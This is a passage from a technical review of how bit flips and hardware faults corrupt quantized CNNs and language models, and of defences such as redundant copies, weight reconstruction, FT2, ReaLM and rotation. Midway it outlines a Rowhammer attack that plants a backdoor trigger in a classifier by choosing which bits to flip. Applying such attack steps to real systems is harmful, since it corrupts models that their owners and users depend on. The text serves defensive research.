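Even in an INT8 network, biases usually stay at 32 bits or in floating point. Normalization parameters usually have higher precision too, because rounding them reduces accuracy.

Abumandour flipped each bit of several quantized networks, one at a time. Flips in the 8-bit weights rarely mattered, but a single flip in the high-precision parameters, which occupied a few short stretches of memory, could reduce a network's accuracy to chance.

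This lets someone attack a network if they know its architecture, and so where these parameters are, but not their values. Abumandour simulated an attacker who flips random bits within them. The parameters made up between 0.4% and 4.1% of the six networks, and the attack needed few flips. DenseNet121 fell from 84% accuracy to chance after a median of 14 flips, out of more than 58 million bits. Spreading 50 random flips over a whole model usually had little effect. In GPT-2, an early language model, 20 flips in the high-precision parameters made it produce meaningless text in 32 of 50 trials.

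Because these parameters take up so little memory, Abumandour proposes keeping three copies of them and using the value that at least two copies share. The last two columns show how often 32 random flips lowered accuracy by at least 10%. In the tests with three copies, the flips could land in any copy.

| Network | Median flips to reach guessing | 32 flips, one copy | 32 flips, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
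| AutoEncoder | 16 | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| DS-CNN | 10 | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 32 | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-8 | 7 | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Not reached | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 14 | 99.0% | 0.7% |

The vote also repairs in-range flips, which a bound on the biases would miss. It does not protect the 8-bit weights, so an attacker who knows their values can still search them for damaging bits. Random flips in those weights can occasionally do serious harm too. *Rotated Robustness* reports 500 trials in which random flips hit the INT8 weights of OPT-125M at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The flips did little harm in most trials, but in 26 the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose above 100, and in the worst trial it reached 6,442.

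Stutz and colleagues quantized biases and normalization parameters to 8 bits as well, so no parameters were stored at high precision. At a bit error rate of 1%, a clipped network had a test error of 18.32% with batch normalization and 8.93% with group normalization. One possible reason for the difference is that batch normalization stores the mean and spread of each channel, where bit flips can corrupt them, while group normalization computes them anew for every image.

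Scale factors are the most concentrated risk because a single one can affect a whole layer. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) studied the factors by which an INT8 network divides its 32-bit sums to convert them back to 8-bit activations. In their example, the factor is 134, or 10000110 in binary. Flipping the first bit changes it to 6, which makes every output of the layer about 22 times too large, so most outputs saturate at the two ends of the 8-bit range. Saturation works when only a few values are wrong, but here it erases the differences between nearly all the outputs.

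Gongye and Fei flipped the top bit of each layer's scale factor in two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. More than half of the single flips in ResNet-18 and 35% of those in ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Layers near the input were the most sensitive. Storing three copies would protect scale factors as well as biases, if the software can find them. In models compiled for a widely used AMD-Xilinx accelerator, Gongye and Fei found the scale factors embedded in the program's instructions rather than stored with the weights, so any copy or checksum would have to cover those instructions too.

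## Weight reconstruction in quantized networks

Keeping three copies of the few high-precision numbers in an INT8 network takes little extra memory, but doing the same for all the 8-bit weights would triple the memory they need. A range check also helps little, because a bit flip can change a weight from +3 to −125 without taking it outside the layer's normal range. A defence for INT8 weights therefore has to limit how far a flip can move a weight within that range.

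Nearby weights can help show whether a weight's value is plausible. A weight of −125 is suspicious in a group whose other members lie between −9 and 12, even if it would be normal elsewhere in the layer. *Defending Bit-Flip Attack through DNN Weight Reconstruction* (Jingtao Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) proposes a defence that combines nearby weights. *HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes this defence as adding a reconstruction step at each layer. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) explains that this step distributes the effect of a changed weight over other weights by averaging, quantizing and clipping.

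### A group of eight weights

This simple example combines the three operations. The group size, rounding step and limit are invented and may differ from those in the published method. The weights are two's complement integers, as in the INT8 examples above.

1. Compute the average of the eight stored weights.
2. Subtract the average from each weight to get its deviation.
3. Round each deviation to the nearest multiple of 4.
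4. Clip each deviation to the range from −12 to 12.
5. Add the average back and use the result as the weight.

If *w* is a stored weight and *a* is the average of its group, the rebuilt weight is

*a* + clip(round(*w* − *a*), −12, 12)

Suppose the group is 3, −5, 12, 7, −9, 4, 10 and 2, whose average is 3. The third weight is 9 above the average, and this deviation rounds to 8, so the rebuilt weight is 11 instead of 12. Without a fault, none of the eight weights changes by more than 1.

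If the first bit of the first weight flips, 3 becomes −125. The average falls by 128/8 = 16, from 3 to −13. The damaged weight's deviation from the new average is −112. Clipping limits this deviation to −12, so the rebuilt weight is −13 − 12 = −25.

| Stored, no fault | Rebuilt, no fault | Stored after the flip | Rebuilt after the flip | Change in the rebuilt weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −125 | −25 | −28 |
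| −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| 12 | 11 | 12 | −1 | −12 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | −1 | −8 |
| −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | −1 | −12 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −4 |

The damaged weight now moves by 28 instead of 128, but five of its seven neighbours move too. Whether this is a good trade depends on the activations that the weights multiply:

| Activations | Output error without reconstruction | Output error with reconstruction |
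|---|---|---|
| 1 for the damaged weight, 0 for the others | −128 | −28 |
| 1 for all eight weights | −128 | −68 |
| 0 for the damaged weight, 1 for the others | 0 | −40 |

In the last row, the flip would have had no effect without the defence. Reconstruction reduces the worst errors but introduces some new, moderate ones, which networks usually tolerate.

Rounding matters mainly for small flips. If the last bit of the first weight flips, the weight changes from 3 to 2 and the average falls to 2.875. Each deviation still rounds to the same multiple of 4 as before, so all eight rebuilt weights fall by 0.125.

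Flipping more bits in the same weight gains an attacker little. *DeepNcode* (2024) examined 158,310 weight changes that three attacks had made in 8-bit networks. Most flipped one or two bits of a weight, and none flipped more than four. In the example, the lowest value any combination of flips can produce is −128, only 3 below −125, and clipping would still keep the deviation at −12.

### The average, the limit and retraining

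A flip affects the neighbouring weights because the example recomputes the average from the stored weights each time. If the fault-free average of 3 had been kept in safe storage, the damaged weight would have become −9 and its neighbours would not have changed. But the average would then need protection, because in ordinary memory an attacker could flip its first bit, which would turn 3 into −125 and pull all eight weights to −113.

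Larger groups make a recomputed average more stable. In a group of 64, the same flip would shift the average by only 2. Most neighbours would then stay within the limit and, apart from rounding, keep their values. But the average of a large group is a less accurate estimate of any one weight, so the limit may have to be wider.

A tight limit also changes correct weights. If a group with an average of 3 contains a correct weight of 60, reconstruction changes it to 15 every time the network runs, whether or not there has been an attack. The network has to learn weights that still work after reconstruction, much as SqueezeNet recovered from weight clipping with further training.

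Gongye and colleagues classify weight reconstruction as a defence that requires retraining. They note that users often lack a model's training data, and that retraining takes computing power and expertise. *DNN-Defender* (2023) also associates the method with resource-intensive training or a loss of performance. The method is therefore poorly suited to someone who only wants to run a downloaded model.

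### A test with an informed attacker

Using the code that the designers of weight reconstruction had published, Tol and colleagues tested the defence against attackers who did not know about it and attackers who did and chose their bit flips accordingly.

Their attack installs a backdoor, which makes the model assign any image containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to a label the attacker chooses. The model should still label other images correctly, so that nobody notices the attack. The attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and has a small set of test images, but not the training data.

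The attack also takes account of what Rowhammer can do. Only about 0.036% of the memory cells in one profiled 128 MB buffer could be flipped. For a single target bit, the attacker could almost certainly find a suitable 4 KB page of memory in that buffer. For two chosen bits in the same page, the probability was 3%, and for three it was 0.003%. The attack therefore flips at most one bit per page, which holds 4,096 INT8 weights. It prepares the flips as follows:

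1. Adjust the trigger so that it pushes images towards the chosen label.
2. Divide the weights into as many stretches as there are flips, and pick the weight in each stretch that most affects the attacker's goal.
3. Train only those weights, rewarding both correct labels on ordinary images and the chosen label on triggered ones.
4. Reduce each weight's change to one bit by keeping only the highest bit that changed.

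The attacker repeats these steps, so the trigger and the flips adapt to each other. Tol and colleagues applied the attack to an 8-bit ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label.

| Test | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.46% | 91.77% |
| Reconstruction, attacker unaware of it | 32.89% | 91.02% |
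| Reconstruction, attacker aware of it | 94.04% | 89.51% |

One passage in the paper gives the first row's accuracy as 97.77%. This must be a misprint, because the model reached only 92.62% before the attack and the paper's results table has 91.77%. The first row comes from a simulation in which every chosen bit flips. When Tol and colleagues carried out the same attack on real memory, its success rate was 89.58%.

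Reconstruction blocked most of the attack when the attacker didn't know about the defense, although about a third of triggered images still received the wrong label. When the attacker did know, reconstruction didn't reduce the success rate at all, but the attacked model was about two percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than in the undefended case. The model's owner might not notice such a small drop.

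A defence can still be useful if it forces an attacker to make many more flips. The attack on the undefended model used 95 flips, but Tol and colleagues do not give the number for the informed attack. The undefended network fills only 116 pages, so if the informed attack kept to one flip per page and the defended model took up no more memory, reconstruction increased the number of flips by at most 22%.

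The backdoor result comes from only one attack on one small network, and the defence was designed for attacks that try to destroy accuracy instead. Reconstruction limits the damage from each flip, so it might force an informed attacker who wants to destroy accuracy to make more flips, as weight clipping did in the tests by Stutz and colleagues. But the backdoor result is not evidence that it would, and a designer should not count on it.

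### Why knowing the method helps so much

In the group of eight, an attacker unaware of the reconstruction might plan for one weight to fall by 128. After reconstruction, that weight has instead fallen by 28 and five others have fallen by smaller amounts, so a trigger designed for the planned change may not work.

An informed attacker avoids this mismatch by adding the reconstruction step to a private copy of the model and evaluating every possible flip by its effect on the rebuilt weights. Because reconstruction is deterministic, a set of flips that works on the copy will also work on the real model. The attacker needs no secret information beyond the weights, which the attacker is already assumed to know in this kind of attack.

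An attacker can also overcome the limit on each group by flipping bits in several groups. If the eight activations in the example are all 1, one flip lowers the output by 68 instead of 128. Flipping a bit in a second group that feeds the same output and responds in the same way brings the total drop to 136. A real layer has many groups, and the attacker can search for those where the changes to neighbouring weights help the attack. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can also adapt the trigger to whatever changes remain possible.

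Other defences in the same study resisted the attack better. Piecewise weight clustering is a training method that pushes the weights towards two clusters. With 112 flips, Tol and colleagues reached a success rate of only 43.42% while keeping accuracy at 89.66%. They could raise the success rate to 98.49%, but accuracy then fell to 9.9%, which would reveal the attack. They attacked the clustered model itself, so this result is more comparable with the informed test than with the unaware one.

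Binary networks, which store each weight as a single bit, did better still. A binary ResNet-32 fills only 65 pages, so an attack limited to one flip per page could make at most 65 flips, which were not enough to install the backdoor. Part of that protection comes from the per-page limit, so it might not hold against a method that can flip more than one bit per page. Binary weights also reduce accuracy.

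### Later work

Research since 2020 has largely turned to other defences, and there seems to be no published repair of weight reconstruction from 2025 or 2026, nor a second test of it against an informed attacker. Members of the original team worked on binary networks in *RA-BNN* (2021) and on a detection method called RADAR. *The Unlikely Hero* (2024) says that RADAR computes a checksum over the top bits of each group of weights and sets the group to zero if the checksum no longer matches. This is also zeroing, but a checksum triggers it instead of a bound, so it can catch in-range flips. An informed attacker could evade RADAR by leaving the top bits alone, as Tol and colleagues note, and could still change an INT8 weight by 64 by flipping its second-highest bit.

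A more direct defence against an informed attacker is to keep moving the weights in memory. Gongye and colleagues' HammerDodger does this by regularly shuffling the channels of each layer. The network's output stays the same if the next layer's inputs are reordered to match. A layer with *n* output channels has *n*! possible orders, and the attacker can't prepare for all of them.

Gongye and colleagues suggest shuffling the weights every second, because the best known technique for moving a target weight into a vulnerable part of memory and flipping one of its bits takes dozens of seconds. By then, the bit at that location belongs to another weight, so a carefully chosen flip becomes roughly random and usually does little harm. A few random flips can still hit a sensitive bit, so HammerDodger also compares the network's outputs on 20 stored images with the correct outputs and reloads the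 model if they differ too much. HammerDodger needs no retraining. DNN-Defender has a similar aim but swaps data inside the memory chip.

Shuffling might also help weight reconstruction withstand an attacker who knows how it works, because the attacker would not know which weight a given bit flip would hit. Randomly regrouping the weights would probably harm a network trained with fixed groups, but moving whole channels would keep the groups intact if each group lies within one channel. The combination would need its own test, and most of the protection might come from the shuffling.

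Weight reconstruction also depends on the program that carries it out. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) developed a defence for neural networks compiled into standalone programs. They found that defences built for frameworks such as PyTorch do not protect these programs, because compilation gives attackers new targets. A compiled model with weight reconstruction would therefore need protection for both the weights and the instructions that rebuild them.

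## Bounding transformers and language models

Researchers developed most of the defences described so far for image classifiers, which process each input once. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses each token as input for the next, so a momentary fault can affect the rest of the text. Nearly all language models are transformers. Bounds are harder to place in a transformer because its activation functions cover only a small part of the computation, and harder to set because some of its normal activations are very large.

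### How a corrupted value travels

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block starts with attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the earlier keys to get scores, which softmax turns into shares that add up to 1. These shares determine how much of each earlier value the token receives. Attention then multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, the output projection. The rest of the block, called the MLP, expands the vector, applies an activation function and shrinks the vector again with a down projection.

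Attention and the MLP each add their output to their input vector. This residual connection keeps the earlier information even if one output is lost. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a check can therefore replace NaN with 0 with little harm to the model's output. But the residual connection also carries a huge value into every later block.

Normalization then spreads the error from one number to the rest of the vector. The model rescales the vector before attention and again before the MLP, often by dividing it by its root mean square. The vector (1, −1, 1, −1) has a root mean square of 1, so it stays the same. If a fault turns the first number into 1,000, the root mean square rises to about 500 and the vector becomes about (2, −0.002, 0.002, −0.002). The corrupted number is now within a normal range, and the three correct ones are close to zero. A range check placed after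 the normalization would pass all four, so the check has to come before it.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *ReaLM* that faults in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B did the most harm in the output projection and the last layer of the MLP, whose results go into the next normalization. Errors in the attention scores spread less because softmax keeps its outputs between 0 and 1.

Errors also pass from one token to the next. The model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and stores the keys and values in the KV cache. It then generates one token at a time, processing only the newest token and reading the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache. A wrong key or value can influence every later token, and so can a wrong token, because the model continues from it.

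### Which faults do the most harm

*Not All Errors Are Equal* reports how single bit flips affected three FP16 models, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B-chat and Gemma-7B, on 13 tasks. The table gives their average accuracy on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HumanEval (programming problems). "First token" means the step that processes the last prompt token and produces the first token of the answer.

| Stage of the fault | BoolQ, computed value | BoolQ, stored weight | HumanEval, computed value | HumanEval, stored weight |
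|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.71% | 83.71% | 42.43% | 42.43% |
| Prefill | 82.81% | 82.05% | 40.18% | 38.23% |
| First token | 79.47% | 83.12% | 38.48% | 37.43% |
| A later token | 83.71% | 83.71% | 41.99% | 41.85% |

On BoolQ, the first token is the answer, so later faults don't affect it. Generating a program takes many tokens, so a corrupted weight has more chances to cause errors. Xie and colleagues likewise found that faults during prefill did more harm than faults during later generation, in both summarization and arithmetic.

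These averages do not show the effect of bit position. Phi's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.00% to 62.79% when the flip hit the top exponent bit, but stayed at or above 80.46% for every other bit. Integer formats recovered best from bit flips, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16.

The down projection was the most sensitive part of the last block, and faults there reduced BoolQ accuracy to between 72% and 77% in the three models. The layers that expand the vector were the most robust. The KV cache was less sensitive than the weights, with a loss of at most 0.78 points on a set of science questions, but some layers were again more sensitive than the average. Flips in the cache of Phi's layer 8 left accuracy at 82.50%, while flips in layer 9 reduced it to 73.33%.

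In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the registers that GPU instructions use. They tested two sizes each of GPT2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 and counted any changed token as silent data corruption. On average, one flip crashed the run or changed the output in 21.7% of runs. Flipping bit 30, the top exponent bit of an FP32 number, silently changed the output in 23.4% of runs for GPT2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. The rate was below 1% for the low-order bits.

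Range restriction can't prevent most of the crashes, because many come from corrupted memory addresses. Address errors also caused 11% of the 200 silent corruptions that Chai and colleagues traced. In one of these, the GPU wrote a correct number to the wrong place, an error that a range check could easily miss.

Chai and colleagues found that the final layer, which gives each possible token a score, was the most vulnerable. This is compatible with the results of *Not All Errors Are Equal*, which did not include that layer in its comparison within a block. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* ranks attention and the MLP as more sensitive than the final layer. However, it flips bits at a fixed rate per bit, so larger components receive more flips, and the MLP alone typically holds over 60% of the parameters. Its ranking therefore shows where a given memory error rate does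 the most damage, while the ranking by Chai and colleagues is closer to a measure of how dangerous a single fault is.

The hallucination study tested reasoning models on competition mathematics and other models on programming, with bit error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ in the parameters. It sorted the bad outputs into four types: faulty logic, unexpected switches of language, answers that stop early, and meaningless tokens. At low rates, most bad outputs were fluent text with faulty logic, which a user could easily take for an ordinary model error. At high rates, the models produced gibberish. In programming, this change was abrupt. Faulty logic dominated up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, and above that rate all the corrupted outputs were meaningless.

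The studies differ on which blocks need protection most. In Phi, accuracy was lowest when faults hit the last three blocks, but only by one or two points. Xie and colleagues found the early blocks more vulnerable, and in Llama-3.2-3B, Chai and colleagues measured by far the highest error rate in the first layer. It would be unwise to omit checks from some blocks based on results from another model.

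### Why thresholds are hard to set

Even without faults, some activations in language models are far larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues found that most outputs of the down projection in an early block of Vicuna-7B were close to 0, but a few were in the thousands. *Rotated Robustness* gives the largest activation entering one early layer of Qwen2.5-7B as 141, about six times its cutoff for a highly sensitive channel. The corresponding maximum in a layer of Llama-2-7B was 9.44, so a clipping threshold that suits one model can be useless for another.

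Suppose the bound for the Vicuna layer is 4,000. In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.01 gives about 655, which is within the bound. The result also stays within the bound for any other correct value below about 0.06. Since most of the layer's outputs are close to 0, the bound could miss many of these errors. A bound of 10 would catch the error in this example, but it would also clip the large normal values to 10 on every run.

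BF16 makes detection easier, because the same flip produces a number around 10³⁶. Saturation would still replace that number with the bound, 4,000, which is a large error if the correct value was 0.01. Zeroing would almost restore the correct value. But if an unusual prompt pushed a normal activation from 3,900 to 4,100, zeroing would erase it, which is why Sun and colleagues choose saturation. Separate bounds for each channel might help, since extreme values tend to recur in the same few channels. RangeGuard avoids the problem for stored values by comparing each one with its own former range.

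The bounds also depend on the text used for profiling. Sun and colleagues set bounds for OPT-6.7B with other datasets, including tweets, programming problems and translations, and then tested it on questions from SQuAD 2.0. Without any faults, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09% to 1.81%. It is unclear how they calculated these figures, because they report using 50 questions, and one wrong answer in 50 would be 2%. They compare this loss with SDC rates of 0.92% to 3.03% in unprotected models. As with the Dave steering model, this comparison makes the bounds look better than they are, because the loss occurs even without a fault, and most runs have no fault.

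### Global Clipper and FT2

Ranger checks values after activation functions, which a language model's blocks have only inside the MLP. Global Clipper, which Syed and colleagues designed for transformer object detectors such as Lite-DETR, adds checks to the linear layers (matrix multiplications) inside attention and also replaces NaN values. MaxiMals, a method for vision transformers, checks the outputs of attention and of the MLP.

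FT2 is designed for language models and takes its bounds from the request that the model is processing:

1. Before use, find the critical layers. A linear layer is critical if no activation function or scaling step comes between it and the next linear layer.
2. While the model processes the prompt and generates the first token, record the smallest and largest output of each critical layer. Replace any NaN with 0.
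3. Double these bounds.
4. For all later tokens, saturate the outputs of the critical layers at the bounds and continue to replace NaN with 0.

This method needs no profiling data, which for a language model may be unavailable or take days to process. Activations for the first token and later tokens should have similar ranges because they share the same prompt. The bounds still need to be widened, which step 3 does by doubling them. On arithmetic problems with Qwen2-7B, the original bounds clipped so many normal values that they caused more errors than having no protection. Widening them by a factor of 1.25 was enough to fix this, and factors up to 2.5 worked about equally well.

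Sun and colleagues tested the rule in step 1 on GPT-J-6B by leaving one type of linear layer unprotected at a time. When that layer was the value projection, the output projection or the last MLP layer, 0.75% to 1.82% of faults still gave wrong answers. For the other layers, the figure was 0.29% to 0.38%. Outputs of the query and key projections are often between 1 and 2 in magnitude, so flipping the top exponent bit tends to produce NaN. A later check can remove the NaN, and the residual connection compensates for much of the loss.

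They then compared the methods on seven FP16 models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters, using question answering and arithmetic tasks. In each run, they flipped one random bit, two bits or one exponent bit in a single computed value. An answer counted as silent data corruption only if its meaning was wrong.

| Method | Linear layers checked | Average SDC rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | None | 2.83% |
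| Global Clipper | Value and output projections in attention | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | Output projection and last MLP layer | 0.81% |
| FT2 | All critical layers | 0.25% |
| FT2 with bounds from offline profiling | All critical layers | 0.20% |

FT2 reduced the SDC rate by 92.92% on average. In the worst case, OPT-2.7B with exponent flips, the rate fell from 9.79% to 0.27%. The small difference between the last two rows is good evidence that one prompt can provide usable bounds. The comparison is less fair to Global Clipper and MaxiMals, which were made for vision models and had to be rebuilt by Sun and colleagues from published descriptions. Global Clipper's weak result here is little evidence of how well it protects object detectors.

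FT2 has no bounds while the model generates the first token. Sun and colleagues found this acceptable in OPT-6.7B, where faults at that stage made at most 0.41% of answers wrong as long as FT2 replaced NaN values. But their models generated 60 or 180 tokens, and the first was often an unimportant word such as "the". If the first token is the whole answer, as on BoolQ, FT2 can do little beyond replacing NaN values.

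*Not All Errors Are Equal* proposes a remedy that could fill this gap. The model generates the first token a second time from the KV cache and starts again if the two tokens differ. This caught 82.20% of the harmful faults in prefill and first-token generation. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache, so both attempts produced the same wrong token.

FT2 also protects stored weights poorly. If a weight is already corrupted when a request arrives, the huge activations it causes become part of the recorded range, and the doubled bounds let them through. Sun and colleagues assume that ECC protects memory, so their tests don't cover this case. Bounds saved from a fault-free run would be safer against Rowhammer.

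### Using INT8 for the sensitive layers

A number format with a narrow range can also limit errors. *Not All Errors Are Equal* tests this by running Phi's down projections in INT8 and leaving the rest in FP16. This raised BoolQ accuracy from 79.35% to 81.74% when a fault occurred during first-token generation, but lowered fault-free accuracy from 84.00% to 82.93%.

This is a bad trade for most users, because it would improve average accuracy only if such faults hit more than about 31% of runs. Better quantization could reduce the loss, and a model that already runs in INT8 gets the benefit anyway.

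### Checking sums instead of ranges

ReaLM, by Xie and colleagues, checks a layer's arithmetic for errors. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 5 and 6 by the weights (1, 2) for its first output and (3, 4) for its second. The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The chip can get the same total by first adding the weights for each input, which gives 4 and 6, and then computing 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a bit flip turns 39 into 103, the outputs add up to 120, which doesn't match 56, so the chip detects the error even if 103 is a normal value for that layer.

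Such checksums can therefore detect in-range flips in computed values. They don't detect a corrupted weight if the chip adds up the weights after the corruption, because both totals then contain the same error. Like Sun and colleagues, Xie and colleagues assume that ECC protects memory.

ReaLM recomputes a result only when the errors are likely to matter, whereas an ordinary checksum method recomputes after every error, however small. ReaLM ignores errors below a size limit, which falls as the total error grows, and counts the rest. If the count exceeds a second limit, the chip repeats the multiplication at its normal voltage. Layers such as the key projection tolerate a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors does serious harm. The output projection and the last MLP layer tolerate only small errors.

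ReaLM aims to save energy by running the chip at a lower voltage and repairing the errors this causes. Xie and colleagues simulated a chip that normally runs at 0.9 V. At 0.72 V, errors in the key projection of OPT-1.3B raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM, which used 23.11% less energy than earlier methods. The remaining increase is partly a design choice, because they set the limits to allow an increase of 0.3. In the output projection and the last MLP layer, ReaLM saved only 2% to 3%, because few errors there are safe to ignore.

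ReaLM returns an exact result when it recomputes, while FT2 continues with an approximate one. But FT2 runs as software on existing GPUs, and ReaLM needs extra circuits in the chip. ReaLM is also designed for multiplying whole matrices. When a model generates text for a single user, each step multiplies a matrix by one vector, often in a separate unit that ReaLM doesn't cover.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* applies ordinary checksums only to layers that shrink the vector or keep its length. In its tests, this prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering less than a third of the matrix multiplication work.

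### Rotating instead of bounding

Checksums and activation bounds both check for errors after they occur. *Rotated Robustness* describes a method that makes errors in INT8 weights less harmful without detecting them. A flipped weight does the most damage when it multiplies a very large activation, so the method spreads each large activation over many channels.

In the simplest case, a rotation replaces two activations *a* and *b* with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 and changes their weights in the same way. Suppose the activations are 6 and 0 and the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, so the output is 0.6. After the rotation, the activations are 4.24 and 4.24 and the weights are 0.283 and −0.141, and the output is still 0.6. If a fault adds 0.5 to the first weight, the output changes by 2.12, compared with 3 without the rotation.

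Each further round of mixing doubles the number of channels that share the large activation and divides its contribution to each by √2. Spread over 4,096 channels, the activation of 9.44 in Llama-2-7B would contribute about 0.15 to each. The method measures the largest activation in every channel on sample text and mixes the most extreme channels most thoroughly. It rotates the weights once, before quantizing them, and rotates the activations while the model runs. It uses no threshold, so it raises no false alarms, but rounding the rotated weights can change the outputs slightly.

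The first test flipped random bits at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in 1,000 trials on each of four models. A trial counted as a failure if perplexity exceeded 100. Without protection, Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of trials and the other three models in 0.1% or 0.2%. With rotation, no trial failed, and Qwen2.5-7B's highest perplexity was 8.43, compared with 6.13 for the undamaged, unrotated model. QuaRot, a rotation method designed to improve quantization, did just as well.

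The second test ran Rakin and colleagues' search for the most damaging bits separately on each protected model. Without protection, all eight models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after between 2 and 18 flips. With *Rotated Robustness*, OPT-125M withstood 79 flips, compared with 40 with QuaRot. SmolLM2-360M survived all 100 flips with *Rotated Robustness* but failed at 43 with QuaRot. The five largest models survived 100 flips with either rotation method. Choosing channels by their activations kept the perplexity of Llama-2-7B at 5.31 after 100 flips, whereas applying the same amount of mixing to random channels let it rise to 181,000.

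The third test assumed an informed attacker who wants to recreate a known single-bit failure in the rotated model.

| Model | Perplexity before and after the original flip | Flips needed with QuaRot | Flips needed with *Rotated Robustness* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25 → 2,480 | 2,714 | 1,906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 → 428,000 | 12,341 | 6,133 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.2 → 21,800 | 12,264 | 12,197 |

These numbers make rotation look safer than it is, because an attacker can search for a new failure that suits the rotated weights instead of recreating the old one. In OPT-125M, the search in the second test needed only 79 flips, even though it did not use the details of the rotation. The third test therefore shows that rotation removes particular weak points, but it doesn't establish the minimum number of flips an attacker needs.

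The tests covered only the INT8 weights of linear layers, not the embeddings, normalization parameters, scale factors or stored data that defines the rotation, all of which an attacker might target instead. Rotation would also give floating-point weights little protection. If a flip turns a weight into 10³⁸, making the activation 64 times smaller still leaves an enormous error, so those weights need a bound or an exact repair.

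## What the checks cost in time and memory

A range check runs on every input, although very few inputs coincide with a fault. In published measurements, one pair of bounds per layer adds about 2% to 4% to the average run time and uses almost no memory. The overhead is higher if every neuron has its own bound.

### Counting the operations

The second convolution in VGG16 outputs 64 feature maps of 224 × 224 values, about 3.2 million activations in all. Its filters cover a 3 × 3 patch of 64 input maps, so each activation takes 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 multiply-adds. Saturation adds two comparisons, one for each bound. If a multiply-add counts as two operations, the overhead is

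2 / (2 × 576) = 0.17%

The overhead shrinks as the number of inputs to each activation grows. VGG16's first convolution has three input maps (red, green and blue), so each activation takes 27 multiply-adds and the overhead is 3.7%. The last convolutions have 512 input maps and an overhead of 0.02%.

Chen and colleagues' totals for Ranger fit this method of counting. VGG16 took 309.604 billion operations without Ranger and 309.905 billion with it, an increase of 301 million. One image needs about 31 billion operations, so the totals probably cover ten images. Ranger checks about 15.1 million values per image in this network, so two comparisons per value would add 302 million operations over ten images.

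The checks increased the number of operations by an average of 0.53% across the eight networks. The increase was smallest in VGG16 (0.10%) and largest in SqueezeNet (1.58%), whose many 1 × 1 filters need few multiply-adds.

### Why the measured time is higher

On GPUs, the average inference time of the same eight networks rose from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds, or about 2.4%, which is more than four times the percentage increase in operations. The difference between the two increases is probably even larger than this, because slow networks count most in an average of run times, and VGG16, by far the largest of the eight, had the smallest increase in operations.

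Memory traffic is a likely reason. Ranger adds separate minimum and maximum steps to the network, and a separate step may have to read every activation from memory and write it back. In the VGG16 layer above, the activations fill 12.8 MB in FP32, so one pass moves 25.7 MB. These are the times on an imaginary GPU that performs 10 trillion operations and moves 500 GB per second:

| Step | Work | Time |
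|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 3.7 billion operations | 0.37 ms |
| Two comparisons per activation | 6.4 million operations | 0.0006 ms |
| One extra pass over memory | 25.7 MB | 0.05 ms |

The comparisons add 0.17% to the layer's time, but the extra pass adds 14%. This layer is an unfavourable case because no other layer in VGG16 has a larger output. In the last convolutions, an extra pass would add 1.7%. Fast on-chip memory can reduce the added time further.

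Fusing the check into the code that computes the activation avoids the extra pass, because the value is still inside the processor. ReLU already compares each value with 0, so saturation needs only one more comparison, with the upper bound. FT2 fuses only the two checks with each other. It merges PyTorch's clamp and NaN replacement into one function by changing fewer than 20 lines of C++, so each checked layer needs one extra step instead of two.

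### Measured overheads

| Method | Extra run time | Hardware | Compared with | Memory for bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | 2.4% | GPUs | Eight unprotected networks | Two numbers per activation function |
| Software weight check | 2.46% on average | Probably a simulated 1 GHz RISC-V processor | Unprotected FP32 networks | Two numbers per model |
| FitAct | 4.5% to 11.1% | Desktop computer with a Titan V GPU | The same networks with ReLU | 0.6% to 5.4% more memory |
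| FT2 | 3.42% on average, 8.91% at worst | A100 GPU | Seven unprotected language models | 288 to 512 bytes |
| RangeGuard | 0.008% fewer instructions per clock cycle | Simulated V100 GPU | Ordinary ECC | None beyond the existing ECC bits |

The measurements in this table used different hardware and baselines, so the table is a poor way to rank the methods. The figure for the weight check is an average, and Abumandour found that the overhead grew with the size of the model. FitAct is probably slower than Ranger because it reads a separate bound for every neuron and computes an exponential each time it applies its smooth function. Replacing that function with a plain check after training should save some of the time.

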